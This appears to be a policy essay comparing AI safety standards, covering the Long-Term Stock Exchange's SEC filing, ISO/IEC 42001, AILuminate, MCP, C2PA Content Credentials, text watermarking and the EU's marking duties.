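The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the entrepreneur Eric Ries founded in 2016, has proposed private AI safety standards but kept the government involved by filing them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced the filing on 1 December. The proposals would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them.

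A US stock exchange is a self-regulatory organisation and must file its rule changes with the SEC. Minor changes can be quick. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) shows that an exchange filed a fee change on 22 April and that the SEC published it on 5 May, with immediate effect. New duties for listed companies normally need the SEC's approval. The Long-Term Stock Exchange's existing principles for companies went through that process, according to its *Listing Standards*. The principles provide a framework for each company to write its own policies.

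An examination of policies and safeguards is more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than a test of a model's answers. The public report would improve on a certificate because investors and customers could read what the company does. Securities law already requires companies to disclose their risks, and Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. But investors cannot tell from such a warning whether anyone independent has checked the company's safeguards.

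The exchange's weakness is its size. In March 2026, it had three listed companies, Asana, ThredUp and Bladex (CFO Brew, *The stock exchange that asked the SEC for quarterly reporting changes*, 2026). Each was also listed on a major exchange, so any of them could leave and still be publicly traded. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). It could add a second listing on the smaller exchange but is not required to.

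The exchange may have more influence by setting an example. In September 2025, it asked the SEC to let public companies report their results twice a year instead of quarterly, and the SEC's chairman soon called this a good idea. If Nasdaq adopted a similar AI rule, Anthropic would have to undergo the annual examination or move its listing to another exchange.

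## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the Appia Foundation have only announced plans, so neither obliges developers to do anything yet. The other six cases contain requirements or advice, but they seldom cover the same risks. In the table below, "requires a result" means a document sets a condition that a model or its software can fail. "Requires a process" means a company must do something about the risk, such as assess it, but decides for itself how much risk to accept.

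Each cell gives the strongest demand in the documents named at the top, even if it covers only part of the risk. Help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks counts under dangerous capabilities, not harmful answers.

| Risk | ISO/IEC 42001 | AILuminate | OWASP list | MCP | Frontier safety frameworks | EU standards, EU code for general-purpose models, SB 53 | Appia | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
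| False statements | Requires a process | Silent | Offers guidance | Silent | Silent | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
| Harmful answers | Requires a process | Requires a result | Offers guidance | Silent | Silent | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
| Prompt injection and data leakage | Requires a process | Silent | Offers guidance | Offers guidance | Silent | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
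| Unauthorised actions by agents | Requires a process | Silent | Offers guidance | Requires a result | Silent | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
| Poisoning or theft of models | Requires a process | Silent | Offers guidance | Silent | Requires a process | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
| Dangerous cyber or biological capabilities | Requires a process | Requires a result | Silent | Silent | Requires a process | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
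| Misaligned behaviour | Requires a process | Silent | Silent | Silent | Offers guidance | Requires a process | Silent | Silent |
| Machine-written text passed off as human | Requires a process | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Only three of the 64 cells contain "requires a result", and all three requirements are narrow. AILuminate's limits apply to a system only if its developer wants a particular grade. Its weapons prompts test whether a model refuses, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. MCP requires a server to reject a login token issued for a different server, but the login scheme itself is optional.

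Documents that cover more risks tend to require less for each. ISO/IEC 42001 covers all eight because its clauses apply to any risk a company can foresee. MCP covers two and has a firm rule for one of them. A committee can easily agree that companies should assess their risks, but to set a pass mark it also has to agree on a test and on how many failures to tolerate.

The first four entries in the EU and California column depend on the EU's quality-management standard, which applies only to high-risk systems. The OWASP column leaves out ETSI's security baseline, which has requirements on prompt injection, poisoning and agents' permissions.

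Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* distinguishes standards that help products or organisations work together from standards that limit harm to others. Companies adopt shared formats willingly because they benefit when their products work with others. They usually need pressure from a regulator, a customer or the public before they adopt a standard that protects somebody else. MCP's history fits this explanation, although its growth casts doubt on Roberts and Ziosi's view that there is little demand for shared formats in advanced AI.

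Of the 37 cells marked "silent", 16 belong to the two bodies that have published no requirements. Machine-written text accounts for five of the other 21, more than any other risk. It harms readers, who usually have no contract with the company that made the model. Paying customers may want text that passes as their own work, so developers have little commercial reason to mark it.

### A tolerated error rate for false statements

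None of the eight cases sets a maximum rate of false statements. No harmonised standard yet defines "appropriate" accuracy under the EU's AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover testing but will not set a limit.

To set a limit, a committee would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a model writes a report with 50 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The report then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. A limit of 1% per claim is therefore far looser than a limit of 1% per report.

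The committee would also have to decide how to treat a model that declines to answer. Suppose Model A answers all 1,000 test questions and gets 60 wrong, while Model B answers 600, gets 12 wrong and declines to answer the rest. As a share of the answers given, Model A's error rate is 6% and Model B's is 2%. A limit of 3% would ban Model A, even though it gave 940 correct answers and Model B gave only 588. Most people would prefer Model B for drug doses but might well prefer Model A for pub-quiz questions.

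A single error limit for every LLM would therefore be arbitrary, but an organization can justify a limit for a particular task. A bank knows its own interest rates, so it can check every answer its chatbot gives about them. If the bank will tolerate at most one wrong answer in 1,000, it can be 95% confident that the chatbot meets this limit after the chatbot answers a random sample of about 3,000 realistic questions without an error. A general standard could specify how to draw the sample, who grades the answers and how to count refusals, and let the bank or its regulator set the limit.

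### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials is the best-known standard for showing where a piece of media came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation, maintains it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), C2PA draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

When an AI tool that supports the standard creates an image, it goes through these steps:

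1. It writes a manifest, a record stating that the file is new, that AI generated it, which tool did so and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the content and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to the company behind the tool.
4. It embeds the signed manifest in the file.

A program called a validator can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two good outcomes, neither of which shows that the content is true. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the credential or the content. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of recognised signers.

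C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. C2PA describes passing as an independent signal that a product follows the standard correctly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, reporting that certification relied largely on companies' own reports and involved no examination of a product's functions or source code.

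Their security analysis also found faults in the specification itself. An attacker could replace a credential's timestamp undetected, and validators did not have to check whether a company had cancelled a certificate. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming validator reported it as invalid. These examples concern images, but text credentials use the same kind of certificates. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, but the current version, 2.4, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

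### What survives when someone copies plain text

A PDF or an image file has room for a hidden record, but plain text consists only of characters. For plain text, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification therefore encodes the record, called a manifest, as invisible characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes the method. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which are invisible and normally change the appearance of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the method turns each byte of the manifest into one variation selector.

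The software adds these characters to the end of the text. A 1,000-byte manifest adds 1,000 invisible characters, which is more than the number of visible characters in many emails. Version 2.4 of the specification has separate methods for web pages and for structured text such as source code. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the invisible method, the specification reserves that method for cases where no other is feasible.

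The hash covers the visible text, so what survives depends on how much somebody copies and where they paste it.

| What happens to the text | What happens to the credential |
|---|---|
| Someone copies all of it into software that keeps invisible characters | It survives and should still verify |
| Someone copies only the first paragraph | It stays behind |
| Someone copies only the last paragraph, with the invisible characters | It comes along, but the hash no longer matches |
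| Someone changes a word | It remains, but the hash no longer matches |
| Someone retypes the text or takes a screenshot | It is gone |
| Someone pastes the text into software that deletes invisible characters | It is gone |

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* states that the characters persist through copying and pasting, but gives no test results. Encypher says it wrote the text specification, and it sells a service based on that specification. Buyers should ask for a test across common email programs, social networks and word processors, which would be inexpensive.

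Constable and Hadley object on different grounds. In a paper for Unicode's technical committee, they argue that the method uses valid characters in a way that Unicode's rules do not allow. Unicode has already abandoned or discouraged several similar schemes for hiding information in text. Constable and Hadley concede that this method is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.

Even a perfect version of Content Credentials for text would do little against deliberate deception. A seller who posts hundreds of generated reviews under invented names can delete the invisible characters that carry the credential, or use a model that never adds them. C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials, but this is hard to apply to text because nearly everything people have written lacks a credential too. Content Credentials are useful to a newspaper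 that wants to prove an article is its own, or to a company willing to disclose its use of AI.

### Watermarks and the EU's marking duty

A watermark survives copying better because it is in the choice of words. In one common scheme, a secret rule sorts the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before each token, and the model picks green tokens more often. A detector that has the rule counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens of human text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is almost six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

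In a 20-token text, the same 70% share would mean 14 green tokens, less than two standard deviations above the expected 10. Human text would often reach 14 by chance, so watermarks work poorly on short messages. Paraphrasing also weakens them, because the new words bring the green share back towards half. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) rates this scheme as fragile to paraphrasing. It lists another scheme that survives changes to about 40% of the text, and notes that SynthID, Google's system, needs long passages. No watermark is secure against a determined attacker who can inspect the whole system.

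The EU's AI Act legally requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary and separate from the one for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

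Under the code, free-form text longer than 200 tokens should carry a watermark. The code normally requires two layers of marking, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that one layer is enough for such text because the text cannot carry metadata. The code's experts and C2PA therefore disagree about whether plain text can hold a credential. The 200-token threshold is statistically reasonable, but it exempts most product reviews.

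Ordinary readers will not benefit much either. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts access to specialists. The restriction is sensible because a false alarm could lead a school to accuse a student of cheating, but a shopper who suspects a review is machine-written still can't check it. If the table included this code, the last row would gain a "requires a result", because a long text either carries a detectable watermark or doesn't. That requirement would cover only the watermark, and not whether readers know what wrote the text.

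### The same companies in many initiatives

Google and OpenAI take part in at least seven of the eight cases. Both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, have signed the EU's code for general-purpose models and write their own safety frameworks. They also help to write or govern the rules at MLCommons, Appia, the planned Standards Authority and the foundation that runs MCP. Anthropic and Microsoft each take part in at least six cases.

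A wider survey by Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents, mapped 18 AI security initiatives up to August 2026. Zenity counted "at least six" launches between April and August, and the 18 also include older bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Google and Microsoft each appeared in 10 of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight, which supports the claim that a few companies take part in many of them but does not show that those companies control the field. The Open Secure AI Alliance excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and has more than 100 other participants, while Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has over 50 general members. Several of the newest initiatives have not published member lists, so the counts may change. Zenity concludes that a few companies often lead but are not the only ones present. Zenity sponsors the Coalition for Secure AI, one of the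 18, and sits on its governing board.

Overlapping membership has not prevented duplicated work. Zenity found seven initiatives working on the security of agents. Six of them, including OWASP and MLCommons, had no shared working group, although several had the same corporate supporters. Only two or three initiatives dealt with certification, and about as many with catastrophic risks. A toolmaker could therefore implement several incompatible rules for identifying agents without anyone checking whether it followed any of them.

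### Small firms, civil society and poorer countries

Formal standards bodies are open to many more countries than are usually represented in the consortia. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, had 45 participating countries and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. Even so, Roberts and Ziosi concluded from the interviews that small and medium-sized companies, civil society organisations and countries in the Global South were under-represented.

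Lack of time is a large part of the problem. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedure, and ISO's fastest track produces a standard in 18 months. Another said that well-paid company experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Delegations from richer countries were larger and more active, while members from the Global South often abstained from votes.

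Interviewees also described how a multinational company can gain influence under ISO's rule of one vote per country. It places employees on several national committees, each of which helps decide how its country votes. Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews cannot measure how often this happens. Interviewees described OpenAI, by contrast, as largely absent from formal bodies, though it has since appointed someone to lead its standards work.

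Some interviewees saw a drawback to wider participation: new participants who could not attend regularly reopened questions on which the committee had almost agreed. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, along with better training. Continuing grants would widen participation and also keep fewer questions from being reopened, because people with steady funding can attend often enough to know what the committee has already settled. NIST and the AI Standards Hub have also invited a wider public to comment on drafts, but some civil society participants doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence.

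### The case for private standards as second best

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest argument for governing AI mainly through private standards. They compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, because the ideal regulator, which would be expert, fast and democratically accountable, does not exist. They concede a drawback on each of their four dimensions but conclude that private standards are the best attainable option.

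| Dimension | Advantage over regulation | Cost they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Governance architecture | Rival standards compete, and companies can try different methods before settling on one | Nobody has to adopt a standard, and companies may favour weak ones |
| Stakeholder involvement | People close to the technology help write the rules, alongside other groups | Industry may capture the process, and others may be unable to take part |
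| Agility | Standards can change quickly | A committee may standardise too early, and speed can reduce legitimacy |
| Scale | A standard crosses borders more easily than a law | Governments compete over whose standards prevail |

In discussing governance architecture, Mueller and Yoo cite Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it had better range and speed. Users could judge both for themselves. Safety standards seldom win customers this way, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge for standards against algorithmic bias.

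They expect the threat of regulation and a public backlash to keep companies from choosing lenient standards. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because it abandoned its promise to pause and criticism did not lead it to restore the promise. The threat of regulation is weakest when governments lose interest, which is also when the public depends most on voluntary standards.

Mueller and Yoo also argue that regulators would struggle to set performance targets because AI's risks are hard to reduce to simple measures. That is true of misaligned behaviour, but a private body faces the same difficulty. Where a test exists, as for weapons instructions, a regulator could adopt it as easily as a consortium could.

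Agility and stakeholder involvement are harder to combine than Mueller and Yoo suggest. They recommend consensus standards from open processes with many kinds of participants. Among the eight cases, the documents produced quickly came mostly from small groups, such as MCP's maintainers, while ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's harmonised standards took a long time to develop. The EU's code for general-purpose models is a partial exception, since its experts worked quickly and took outside comments, but a public authority organised the process.

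There is better evidence that private standards can spread across countries. India and Slovenia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without having to agree on a law, and companies from many countries use MCP. But the European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. Values also differ between countries. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring.

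### Settled problems for formal bodies, new ones for newer institutions

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies such as ISO use mostly management and process standards to address "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well. Newer institutions, such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems and update them often. Formal bodies would refer to those specifications instead of writing competing ones.

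They considered replacing the formal bodies with new institutions, as happened with internet standards, but companies had a commercial reason to agree on internet protocols that they lack for safety rules. They also considered having the formal bodies work faster, but those bodies would then risk losing the careful consensus that gives their documents authority and would probably still be slower than a consortium.

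The proposal works well for harmful answers. A company can use AILuminate's changing prompts within the lasting procedures of ISO/IEC 42001, and MLCommons already helps write the related ISO documents. The proposal works less well for security, because a single risk can have both settled and changing remedies. Limiting an agent's permissions is a settled remedy for prompt injection, so ETSI could make it a requirement. Filters that detect injected text are still changing, so a faster standards body should set the tests for them.

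Neither the formal body nor the consortium has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The formal body can leave the limit to the specification, and the consortium can say that it only measures risk. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave a reason for this reluctance when they discussed fairness. They said that standards committees settle disagreements on technical grounds and have little experience with disputes about values. If no legislature or regulator sets the limit, the developer will.

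### The demand for enforceable rules

Critics of voluntary standards want duties backed by penalties. They argue that a company can adopt an undemanding standard to look responsible, a practice some call "ethics washing".

SB 53's penalties are less useful when a developer's framework is vague, because the duty they enforce is then vague too. The EU's marking duty is more definite and carries large fines, but paraphrasing can still remove a watermark.

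Making a standard compulsory too early can also spread its faults. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption scheme that allowed law enforcement to read protected messages. The government abandoned it within a few years, partly because a researcher had found serious security flaws. Golaszewski and colleagues make a similar argument about a private standard, warning against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA has fixed the faults they found.

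This objection is weaker for rules that engineers already know how to follow and auditors know how to check, such as refusing a login token meant for another server or removing permissions that an agent doesn't need. Mueller and Yoo would leave governments to hold companies to their commitments and correct market failures. A security flaw whose harm falls on a company's customers, or on people who never chose its product, is a market failure, so their argument is compatible with making these rules compulsory.
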